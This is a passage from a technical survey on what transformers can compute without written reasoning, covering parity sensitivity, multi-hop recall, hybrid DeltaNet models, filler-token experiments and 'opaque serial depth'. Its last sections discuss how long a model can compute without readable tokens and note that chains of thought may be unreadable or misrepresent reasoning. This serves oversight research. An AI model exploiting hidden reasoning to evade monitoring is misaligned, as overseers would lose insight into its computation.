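Hahn and Rofin (2024) linked the difficulty of learning parity to its high sensitivity in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*. Parity has an average sensitivity of $n$. The average sensitivity of majority, which transformers learn well, grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, because flipping one bit changes the output only when the count is close to a tie.

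Attention averages over positions, so in a long input of $n$ bits, changing one bit changes the average by only about $1/n$. The model has to amplify this difference to produce a different answer. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a vector by its spread, which greatly magnifies small differences when the spread is very small. But the spread depends on the weights, so a slight change in the weights also changes the amount of amplification.

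Hahn and Rofin measure this brittleness by adding a random vector $\Delta$ of length $\rho$ to the weights $\theta$ and averaging the squared change in the output $T$. For a transformer with $L$ layers and width $d$ whose answers are $+1$ and $-1$, they prove that

$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x))^2\big] \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n} \;-\; L\,e^{-\Omega(d)} .$$

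The last term is tiny for wide models, so for parity the right-hand side is close to 1. That is the error of a model that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. The change to the weights, however small, ruins the model on long enough inputs. For majority, the bound is zero or below, so it doesn't limit how small the error can be.

This also explains why models that learn parity on short strings fail on longer ones. Even if some weights work at every length, training would have to find them exactly, because any deviation causes errors once the input is long enough.

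Hahn and Rofin tested the theory by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, brittleness increased with string length. For majority and two other low-sensitivity functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly grew. When models learned parity on 25 bits, error stayed high for a long time and then dropped suddenly, just as brittleness jumped. When the running parities were written out, brittleness stayed low even at around 300 bits.

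Transformers' bias toward low-sensitivity functions also affects how they generalize to unseen inputs. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on random yes-or-no functions of 10 bits, showing them between 128 and 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. On the remaining strings, the models followed a less sensitive function than the true one. New models trained on all the strings were less brittle when they learned this less sensitive function than when they learned the true one.

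The proof concerns very long inputs and covers only models in which every position attends to the whole input. It describes the solutions, not how training reaches them, so it does not rule out a training method that finds brittle weights.

### Multi-step questions need much more data

Following a chain of facts is a more typical task than parity, since few everyday questions depend on every token. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest GPT-2 model from scratch on an invented world of 500 people connected by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training text included every fact and some questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model then had to answer new questions without writing down the people in between. The lookup tasks in the lower-bound proofs put the facts in the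 prompt, but here the model had to store them in its weights.

Yao and colleagues repeatedly increased the number of training questions until accuracy passed 80%. The curriculum in the table is a training schedule that moves from questions with fewer steps to questions with more.

| Steps in the question | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Needed with a curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
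| 2 | 40,000 | At most 20,000 | Not applicable |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 100,000 |

When the model was trained on only half of the 2 million four-step questions, its accuracy was 6%. It did generalise when trained on all 2 million, which were an eighth of the possible four-step questions, because it learned to answer the rest as well. It needed so many questions mainly because there are many ways to combine relations. When the first two relations were the same in every question, 20,000 four-step questions were enough.

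The curriculum figures count only questions with the full number of steps, but the saving is still large. Simply mixing easy and hard questions helped much less. Yao and colleagues examined the model at each stage and found that it first learned to retrieve the early facts, then built the later lookups on top of that. Curricula also made the A5 problem learnable, so a model with enough layers may still fail at a serial task because of the order of its training examples.

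Inside the trained model, the lookups happened one after another. Replacing the information about the first person had its strongest effect in the first layer, replacing the second person mattered mainly in layers two and three, and later people mattered in deeper layers. Yao and colleagues argue that this growth in depth may be unavoidable, and they prove that following $k$ facts takes at least

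$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

layers in the worst case, where $p$ is the precision in bits, $d$ the width and $H$ the number of heads. The proof assumes that attention doesn't depend on the person the question starts from. But for the GPT-2 model they used, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit values, the formula allows one layer to handle more than a million steps. The bound is far too weak to explain why four steps spread over several layers. The claim of exponential growth in data also rests on only three values of $k$, although larger models with up to 770 million parameters had the same difficulty.

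### A proof that training finds a chain of thought

Huang and colleagues have proved that gradient descent finds weights that let a one-layer transformer track state using chain of thought. Their transformer has softmax attention and no position information. A prompt might contain the clauses $b = -a$ and $c = +b$ and the starting value $a = -1$. The model writes the values one at a time, first $b = 1$ and then $c = 1$. At each step, attention has to pick out the most recent value and the clause that uses it.

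They prove that transformers trained by gradient descent learn to do this on short problems, including problems based on non-solvable groups, which are NC1-complete. This was the first proof that training can teach a constant-depth transformer to solve problems outside TC0, assuming TC0 ≠ NC1.

How well the model then handles longer problems depends on the structure of the task. Huang and colleagues distinguish two cases:

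- If exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, a model trained on problems of constant length also solves much longer ones, up to a length that grows as a power of the maximum in their setting.
- If many actions lead from one state to another, it only gets to a constant multiple of the training length.

When a model tracks a single line in the five-line puzzle, many permutations have the same effect on that line. For example, 24 of the 120 permutations of five objects move line 1 to row 2. Attention then spreads over irrelevant clauses, and this gets worse as the text gets longer. If the model tracks the whole arrangement instead, only one permutation turns a given arrangement into another. A model that writes more information in each step may therefore generalise further.

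A model can overcome the limit in the second case by training on its own output. It solves problems twice as long as those it was trained on, trains on the solutions and repeats. The number of rounds it needs is proportional to the logarithm of the maximum problem length. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, performance on permutations of five objects matched performance on an easier group after a few rounds. The guarantee still requires training examples that spell out every step, as did the experiments with filler tokens and parity.

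### A more expressive architecture at full scale

The tasks so far are artificial, so it is unclear whether limits of this kind matter for ordinary language models. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the architecture of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. They replaced three quarters of its attention layers with another kind of layer, Gated DeltaNet, and trained the resulting model on up to 6 trillion tokens.

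A Gated DeltaNet layer reads the text from left to right and stores what it needs in a matrix $S$ of fixed size, which it updates at each token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\big(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\big) + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The model computes the vectors $k_t$ and $v_t$ and the numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$, which lie between 0 and 1, from the current token. Suppose $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are almost 1, $v_t$ is zero and $k_t = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The bracket is then almost exactly

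$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps two stored values. A series of swaps can produce any permutation, so a single layer can track the order of five objects through a text of any length. Without the factor 2, the bracket would replace both values with their average, and the model would lose track of which was which. Because the update is linear, hardware can still process many tokens in parallel during training, for instance by multiplying the matrices in a tree, as in the constructions for regular languages.

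Because $S$ has a fixed size, the layer can't recall arbitrary details of a long text, which attention does easily. Merrill and colleagues show that combining both layers can do more than either one. Suppose a program stores a long list of bits and five variables that point into it, swaps the variables many times and then prints the bit that one of them points to. Attention alone can't follow the swaps for all lengths unless TC0 equals NC1, and Gated DeltaNet alone can't store the list. A hybrid model can do both in a constant number of layers. With polynomially many filler tokens, hybrids can solve every problem in NC1. The attention layers translate the problem into a sequence of swaps, as Barrington's theorem allows, and the Gated DeltaNet layers carry them out.

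*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) proves a similar separation for constant-precision models without relying on a conjecture. The task is to look up one bit in a string and flip it if the string's parity is odd. A three-layer hybrid answers immediately. Attention alone needs a chain of thought that grows as a power of the input length, and Gated DeltaNet alone fails even with an unlimited chain unless its memory grows in proportion to the input.

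In small experiments on such tasks, the trained models behaved as the theory predicts. The transformer failed to follow long sequences of swaps, the purely recurrent model failed to recall bits from long lists, and the hybrid stayed almost perfect on the combined task. Without the factor 2, the hybrid's accuracy on that task fell to 57% with 128 swaps, where guessing gives 50%.

The full-sized model also did better than Olmo 3, reaching the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens, and the same prediction error on web text with 35% fewer. Both models had about 7 billion parameters and nearly the same training setup, so this is good evidence that the new layers help. It is less clear that state tracking is the reason. Merrill and colleagues use running code as their main example of a task that requires state tracking, but the hybrid was worse at coding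 than Olmo 3 after the main training phase (17.1 against 19.6 points) and only slightly better after the next one (32.9 against 32.1). The gains on multiple-choice questions were larger.

To compare the architectures over a range of sizes, the researchers trained models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted the usual formula for the prediction error, or loss, with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

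$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.22}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.22}}$$

The only clear difference was in $B$, which was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. With this exponent, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to make the last term equally small. If the exponents are allowed to differ between architectures, the uncertainty is too large to establish an advantage in any single coefficient.

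Merrill and colleagues also offer a theory of why expressiveness would lower $B$. They treat language modelling as a very large number of separate skills, some common and some rare, and assume that a model acquires each skill once it has seen enough relevant tokens. If the architecture can express a skill compactly, $T$ relevant tokens are enough. If it can't, the model has to memorise many individual cases, which takes a larger number $T'$. With a share $\epsilon$ of inexpressible skills, and if the model eventually learns those equally well, $B$ is proportional to

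$$(1-\epsilon)\,T^{\,b} + \epsilon\, T'^{\,b},$$

where $b$ is the exponent on $D$. The exponent itself doesn't depend on $\epsilon$, which matches the finding that all architectures improve with data at about the same rate. As an illustration, suppose that inexpressible skills take 100 times as much data and that the hybrid can express every skill. The measured difference in $B$ would then follow if about 8% of skills were inexpressible for the transformer. Nobody has measured either number.

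One of the paper's results counts against this explanation. Hybrids without the factor 2 tracked state much less accurately in the small experiments, but their loss improved with scale almost exactly as fast as that of hybrids with it. Merrill and colleagues suggest that even the weaker version may express some problems that transformers can't, or that Gated DeltaNet helps for another reason, such as more stable training. Hybrids built with Mamba-2, a recurrent layer limited to TC0, did scale worse than those with Gated DeltaNet, as the theory predicts, but the two layers also differ in other ways.

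## Tests of large language models with their reasoning removed

Large language models now usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so ordinary benchmark scores are little evidence of what they can do in one forward pass. To measure that, researchers make a pretrained model answer immediately, or let it reason and then delete the reasoning before it answers. They also replace the reasoning with filler, which separates the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of having more tokens.

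### The ceiling of a task

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, derive how much accuracy a model must lose without its chain of thought. They call a circuit shallow if it stays within the limits of TC0. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

$$\text{ceiling}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C}\ \Pr_x\big[\,C(x) = y(x)\,\big]$$

Here $y(x)$ is the correct answer to input $x$, and $C$ ranges over circuits, possibly randomized, with depth at most $d$ and at most $n^s$ gates. The definition fixes $d$ and $s$ before $n$ grows because, for any single input length, a large enough circuit can store the correct answer to every input.

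The ceiling is an average, so it depends on which inputs turn up. If almost every A5 sequence contained at most three permutations that move anything, a shallow circuit could pick out those three and multiply them. The ceiling would then be close to 1, even though no shallow circuit solves every sequence (if TC0 ≠ NC1). For random sequences, the ceiling depends on the group:

| Group | Accuracy from guessing | Ceiling |
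|---|---|---|
| Z60, the numbers 0 to 59 added modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 |
| A4 × Z5, a solvable group with 60 elements | 1/60 | 1 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

In S5, a circuit can halve the number of candidates for the product by counting the odd permutations in the sequence, which determines whether the product is odd or even. This method doesn't narrow the candidates in A5. If a circuit did even slightly better than guessing in A5, randomising the sequence many times would again give an exact solution. The last two rows therefore depend on a slightly stronger form of TC0 ≠ NC1.

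He and colleagues prove three theorems, all of which follow from the fact that running a transformer a constant number of times still amounts to a shallow circuit:

- Necessity: if something that doesn't depend on the chain's content replaces the chain, such as filler or a copy of the question, accuracy is at most the ceiling.
- Depth: no shallow computation can write the chains of a model that beats the ceiling, even approximately. If a model is right on 90% of A5 sequences, the chains of any shallow imitator must differ from the model's by at least 0.88, on a scale from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap).
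- Locality: the model produces its answer in one pass after the chain ends, so a shallow circuit can read the answer from the question and the finished chain.

The theorems hold however the model was trained, including by reinforcement learning, but they are asymptotic, like the TC0 bound they come from. The values of $d$ and $s$ depend on the model, and for a deep model the A5 ceiling drops to 1/60 only on long sequences. In Saunshi and colleagues' construction, one layer repeated four times can multiply 16 permutations, so the theorems don't imply that a model with dozens of layers must fail at that length.

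### Small transformers on the four groups

He and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers on these word problems. Models that learned to write the running products solved every A5 test sequence, up to 128 permutations long. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored 71% to 80% with their chain and also fell to the level of guessing without it.

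The drop to guessing matches the Necessity theorem but is weak evidence for it, because accuracy also fell to guessing on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the ceiling is 1. These models had learned only to read the answer from the chain.

Models trained without a chain of thought are a better test. He and colleagues trained such models with the correct running product as the label at every position, as Merrill and Sabharwal did. On products of 128 elements, four-layer models kept full accuracy on Z60 but fell to chance on A5. On A4 × Z5, they almost always narrowed the answer to the right four candidates but did no better than chance among them, so their accuracy was 25%. A shallow circuit can solve the rest of that problem, but training did not find it.

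Models with more layers tracked the A5 product over longer sequences. With 2 layers they were correct for about 8 permutations, with 4 layers for about 30, and with 8 layers for about 110. Merrill and Sabharwal's fit, at the same width but under a slightly stricter standard of accuracy, gives only 23 permutations for 6 layers. Depth helped in both experiments, but the length a given depth can handle evidently varies a lot with the training setup.

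Four-layer models that wrote only every second running product, or fewer, did no better than guessing. This probably doesn't reflect a limit on chain length, because writing every second product takes only two successive lookups per token in a table of 3,600 entries, and four layers are enough for that. In Amiri and colleagues' experiments, small transformers learned parity from every second or third running value.

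### Open-weight models on A5

To test larger models, He and colleagues turned the A5 word problem into a story about rotating an object. Each of the 60 permutations became a named orientation, and the prompt listed the result of applying each rotation to each orientation. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 200 sequences of each length, allowing at most 2,048 reasoning tokens.

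| Qwen3-32B, with its chain / with filler instead | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 62% / 1% | 29% / 1% | 4% / 2% |
| Z60 | 60% / 1% | 14% / 1% | 1% / 1% |
| A4 × Z5 | 65% / 3% | 24% / 1% | 4% / 3% |

No model of any size scored above 3% on A5 without its chain of thought. The paper presents this as agreement with the theory, but the models did just as badly on the other two groups, where the ceiling is 1, which weakens that interpretation. He and colleagues had not expected this result, and they conclude that the models step through all three problems in the same way and don't use the shortcuts that the solvable groups allow. Four steps are also far too few for the number of layers to matter. The experiment shows that these models depend on written steps to use an unfamiliar multiplication table, whether or not the task is serial in the sense of circuit theory.

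### Mathematics problems with the chain erased or shuffled

The same team edited the chains of four open-weight reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They also tested the largest model, Qwen3-32B, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder American school competition. After each edit, the model had to state its answer immediately.

Erasing the chain lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. It lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. The models still got between 13% and 33% of the MATH-500 answers right without a chain, and the largest model got the most right. The share of problems that required the chain was about the same for model sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

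Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The serial work was already done, so the model only had to find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy about as much as erasing them, although the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. For example, a version of Qwen3-14B with extra reinforcement learning scored 87% with its chain intact, 86% with shuffled sentences, 33% with shuffled tokens and 32% with filler.

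He et al. attribute the damage from shuffling tokens to the serial work of putting them back in order, but their theory doesn't support a conclusion that specific. They construct two models that write identical chains but react in opposite ways to shuffling, so a drop in performance may only mean that a model can't read scrambled text.

When its chain of thought was cut off after the first 25%, 50% and 75%, Qwen3-32B solved 13%, 33% and 60% of the AIME 2024 problems. The answer already appeared in the truncated chain in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. So the answer emerges gradually as the model writes the chain, and the model can rarely give it before the chain reaches it.

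These results agree with the theorems but don't test them, because nobody knows the ceiling for real mathematics problems. A benchmark is a fixed list of problems, so its input length doesn't grow and a lookup table could solve all of it. A model can use memorised answers in the same way. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could immediately answer 80% to 90% of the problems in MATH (the collection from which MATH-500 comes) and in past AIME papers. Its success rate was unrelated to the problems' difficulty, which is a strong sign of memorisation.

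### Competition problems answered at once

To avoid that problem, Greenblatt assembled 907 easier competition problems, mostly from an American middle-school contest and obscure Hungarian contests. Success did fall steadily with difficulty on these problems. The prompt gave ten solved examples and told the model to output only a number. One problem was to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Opus 4.5 immediately gave the correct answer, 105.

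Greenblatt tested each model with the plain problem, with the problem stated five times, and with filler that counted from 1 to 300.

| Model | Released | Plain | Five statements | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 19.2% | 21.9% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 20.9% | 20.3% | 20.4% |
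| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 46–47% | 53.7% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |

Scores without reasoning more than doubled from Opus 3 to Opus 4.5, in about 20 months, but GPT-5.1 did little better than GPT-4 had in 2023. A model's ability to answer without reasoning can therefore lag far behind its ability with reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 91% of the same problems when it could reason for up to 12,000 tokens.

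Greenblatt also expressed the results in human working time. When each problem was stated five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a typical AIME qualifier three to four minutes. Opus 4.5 itself estimated these times, so they are rough. The measurements stop at December 2025, several generations of models ago.

The problems a model gets wrong at this level are not necessarily serial. Opus 4.5 failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. There are only 90 three-digit palindromes, and a shallow circuit could test them all at once.

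### Gains from filler and repetition

Pfau and colleagues noted in 2024 that two early commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, scored the same with filler as without it, but warned against assuming that this would hold for larger models. Their caution was justified, because in Greenblatt's tests filler helped the strongest models about as much as repeating the problem did. Opus 3 was the earliest model to benefit measurably from repetition.

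A reader of the post suggested that the longer prompt might only signal to the model that a correct answer is expected, which would be ordinary sensitivity to wording. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 that filler would follow, then leaving it out. Accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as with the plain problem. With filler but no explanation of it, accuracy was 50.4%. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting as filler.

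The gains were larger on pure arithmetic. On expressions with five to seven operations, Opus 4.5 went from 46% to 60% when the prompt stated the problem ten times. Gemini 3 Pro went from 53% to 68% with repetition but fell to 32% with filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a larger drop. Given ten examples, Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers with 91% accuracy. Fibonacci numbers as filler raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but the names of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to almost zero. Filler can disrupt a model because the model still has to process it, even though it carries no information about the problem.

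Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found gains from filler in large open-weight models that had no special training with it. A typical problem in the equation task is to find $3y - 79$ given $x = 51$ and $y = 2x - 21$.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add another to it | 54% → 72% | | |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
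| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

The largest gains came on the equations, even though each step there depends on the one before. That seems to conflict with the theory, in which filler adds parallel workspace but no depth. Brauer and colleagues resolved the conflict by decoding the vectors at each layer and position. For the example above, the model has to compute 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164. Without filler, such values appear one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With filler, they appear in the same order across layers, but spread over the filler positions. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it down. Filler therefore gives the model more room to carry out a sequence of steps that already fits into its layers, without making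 that sequence longer.

Filler tokens after the question, or a second copy of the question, probably help because each added token is a position that can attend to the whole question. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, filler placed before the question, where it can't attend to any of it, didn't help.

Copying the stored vectors at the filler positions from one equation problem into another changed the answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the exact answer to the other problem. So the model uses what it computes at the filler positions, though it also relies on other positions.

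### How much parallel capacity goes unused

These gains require no new weights or layers, so a model answering a short question has abilities it can't fully use because it has too few positions. The unused capacity is small on Greenblatt's competition problems, where filler recovers about 13% of the gap between Opus 4.5's accuracy with and without reasoning. Repetition lets a capable model handle problems that take humans about 1.3 times as long. The gain also levels off quickly. Opus 4.5 scored 51.3% with the problem stated three times and 51.5% with it stated ten times.

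Most of the benefit of written reasoning on these problems must therefore come from something other than extra room for parallel computation. The obvious explanation is that written steps feed results back into the first layer, but models have also had practice using written steps. Pfau and colleagues' small models needed special training data before they could use filler on a parallel task. The large models in these tests had no such training, so their gains from filler may understate what it could do.

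### Recalling several facts in a row

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested a more clearly sequential ability. An example of a two-step question is which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). A three-step example is the state flower of the US state whose position in the order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is goldenrod. The model has to work through these steps without writing anything down. Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7% of the individual facts and answered 97% of the questions correctly with reasoning.

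| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are somewhat less reliable because Google doesn't let users turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted every response with visible reasoning as wrong and put the chance of a large overestimate at slightly under 10%.

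Models combine facts more easily when they can look them up in parallel. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao hypothesised that language models would continue to struggle to compose facts without written reasoning. One of Gao's test questions was the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right all 128 times. On a larger set of such sums, they scored 86% and 89%. When they also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, which adds one more step, their scores fell to 7% and 36%.

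Other experiments suggest that the ability to combine two recalled facts without written reasoning comes late in training and depends on how the model learned the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts, including GPT-4o, could not combine two of them but could combine an invented fact with a real one. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models trained from scratch completed one-step statements about birth years almost perfectly, but most stayed near chance on two-step statements. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% accuracy, and they lost most of their advantage when 500 tokens of background text came before the statement.

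### Rising scores and the number of layers

The developers of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini don't publish layer counts. But if depth has grown as slowly in these models as in other families of large models, most of the improvement in no-reasoning scores must come from better use of the layers. This is compatible with the theorems, because the TC0 bound limits what a fixed-depth model can solve as problems get longer, and these tests contain only short problems. A model's score on such a test can therefore rise from 17% to 100% while the model remains within TC0.

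One of Greenblatt's experiments suggests that the number of layers isn't what stops Opus 4.5 at two or three facts. When the prompt contained tables of all possible facts and repeated them along with the question, the model followed two and three steps perfectly and four steps more than 75% of the time. It has enough layers for four lookups in a row, at least when the facts are in its context.

Recall from the weights is harder, possibly because each fact is available only in certain layers. Brauer and colleagues describe an experiment by Biran and colleagues in which models answering two-step questions identified the intermediate person or place in early layers and looked up the second fact in later ones. Copying a vector from a late layer back into an early one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. In those cases the model had the information it needed, but in too late a layer to use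 it. Depth is therefore a constraint even for two steps, but a larger model could relax it without extra layers by working out the first answer in an earlier layer or by storing the second fact in several layers.

A model's size may matter more for recall than for mathematics. Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4 on the competition problems but worse on the questions that required recalling a chain of facts. One reader of Greenblatt's post guessed that Opus 4.5 is the smaller model because it costs a third as much. If so, better training raised its mathematics scores, but it scored lower on recall because it stores fewer facts.

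## Serial depth calculated from real architectures

The number of layers only roughly measures how many sequential steps a forward pass contains. A single attention layer involves many operations that depend on one another, and for new architectures it can be unclear what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed a more exact measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through anything a human could read.

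### From a network to a number

The definition treats the model as a circuit whose wires carry numbers of fixed precision instead of bits. Each gate either applies a function to one number or combines two, for example by adding or multiplying them. The analyst marks some points in the circuit as interpretable, which for an ordinary language model means the input and output tokens, including the chain of thought. The depth is the longest path from one marked point to the next, in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size must be polynomial in the number of parameters, because otherwise a lookup table could replace the whole model.

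Since a gate combines only two numbers, adding up $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps, in a tree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four values each and one output:

1. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by four weights at once, then sets negative results to zero. That takes 2 steps.
2. Each value in the second hidden layer needs one step to multiply the four earlier values by weights, two to add up the products and one to set a negative result to zero, so 4 in all.
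3. The output needs one step for multiplying and two for adding, so 3.

The total depth is 9. If each hidden layer had 1,024 values, every sum would take 10 steps instead of 2, and the depth would be 25. The number of weights would rise from 24 to about a million.

### Gemma 3 27B

Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. In 52 of the layers, attention reads only the most recent 1,024 tokens, and each of these layers takes 185 steps:

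| Part of the layer | Steps |
|---|---|
| Attention | 75 |
| Feedforward step | 32 |
| Four normalisations | 76 |
| Adding results to the existing vector, twice | 2 |

The other 10 layers read the whole text. With $T$ tokens, each takes $165 + 2\log_2 T$ steps, because attention sums over all positions twice, once for the softmax and once for the weighted values. Looking up the input token and computing the output add 52 steps, so the total is

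$$52 \times 185 + 10\,(165 + 2\log_2 T) + 52 = 11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T .$$

At the full context of 128,000 tokens, the logarithm rounds up to 17 and the depth is 11,662. Doubling the context adds only 20 steps, but each reasoning token allows another full pass. A chain of 1,000 tokens therefore allows up to about 11.7 million sequential steps, with a token visible to the reader at least every 11,662 steps.

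These figures are upper bounds, since finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is probably intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a bound automatically, but it gives a looser bound of 14,856 for the same model because it misses some shortcuts. The bound does not measure how much of the available depth a model uses for reasoning. In the layers described above, normalisation accounts for more steps than attention does, although it only rescales vectors.

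In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for one that uses 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters per token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts. The mixture-of-experts model also had fewer layers than Gemma (28 against 48), and they measured it at 512 tokens instead of a full context.

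### How depth grows in other designs

The same method gives growth formulas for architectures that nobody has built at scale. In this table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the width, $T$ the number of tokens and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ |
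| Continuous latent reasoning | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Unreadable memory kept between queries | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

In a transformer, a hidden path can only go up through the layers, and it ends when the model writes a token. A recurrent network also passes a hidden state from each token to the next within a layer. A path can then move up a layer or across to the next token, but never back down, so its maximum length is the length up through the layers plus the length across the tokens.

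Continuous latent reasoning multiplies the number of sequential steps a model can take. The best-known example is COCONUT, which researchers at Meta proposed in 2024. Instead of choosing a token, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input, so the computation returns to the first layer each time. A model with Gemma 3 27B's layers could take about 11.7 million sequential steps in 1,000 such thoughts, as many as with 1,000 written tokens, but without producing any readable tokens.

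### Deciding what is readable

The results depend heavily on which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this partly to judgement. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed stricter rules in September and published them as a paper in November. According to Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, tokens interrupt a hidden path only if they meet three conditions:

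- The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that humans understand, such as text, code or images.
- Practically all possible outputs at that point have meanings from this initial training.
- Developers have not changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its hidden vectors.

Anyone who knows the architecture and the training plan can check these conditions before training starts. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't violate them, even if it makes the chain of thought unintelligible. Low serial depth guarantees that long computations pass through tokens, but those tokens may be unreadable or may misrepresent the model's reasoning.

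The two papers disagree about whether a weighted mixture of several tokens, fed back into the model, counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would say it does, because the mixture still consists of tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would say it doesn't, because the model never encountered such mixtures in its initial training. For 1,000 reasoning steps, treating the mixture as unreadable makes the depth 1,000 times greater.

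Sheffield and colleagues also count steps differently, using gates that can compute any function of two 32-bit values. One gate can therefore take four 16-bit numbers as input, or multiply two values by fixed weights and add the results. Much of the normalisation also runs in parallel with other operations. These changes reduce the bound for Gemma 3 1B, a smaller model in the family, from 4,490 to 1,954. Depth figures should therefore be compared only between models measured the same way.

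### Depth across open-weight models

For a standard transformer that reads $S$ tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 D \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big).$$

Doubling the number of layers doubles the serial depth, while doubling the width adds four steps per layer. With 2,048 tokens of context, the formula gives about 800 steps for the smallest GPT-3 model and about 8,100 for the largest. The largest model therefore has 10 times the serial depth of the smallest, with 1,400 times as many parameters.

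Across open-weight models, depth has grown roughly as the number of active parameters to the power 0.26, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters is about twice as deep. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and the most efficient number of active parameters grows as the square root of compute. Sheffield and colleagues project that if these three trends continue, depth will double every three to four years.

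No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Closed models probably don't have more than twice that depth, but this isn't known.

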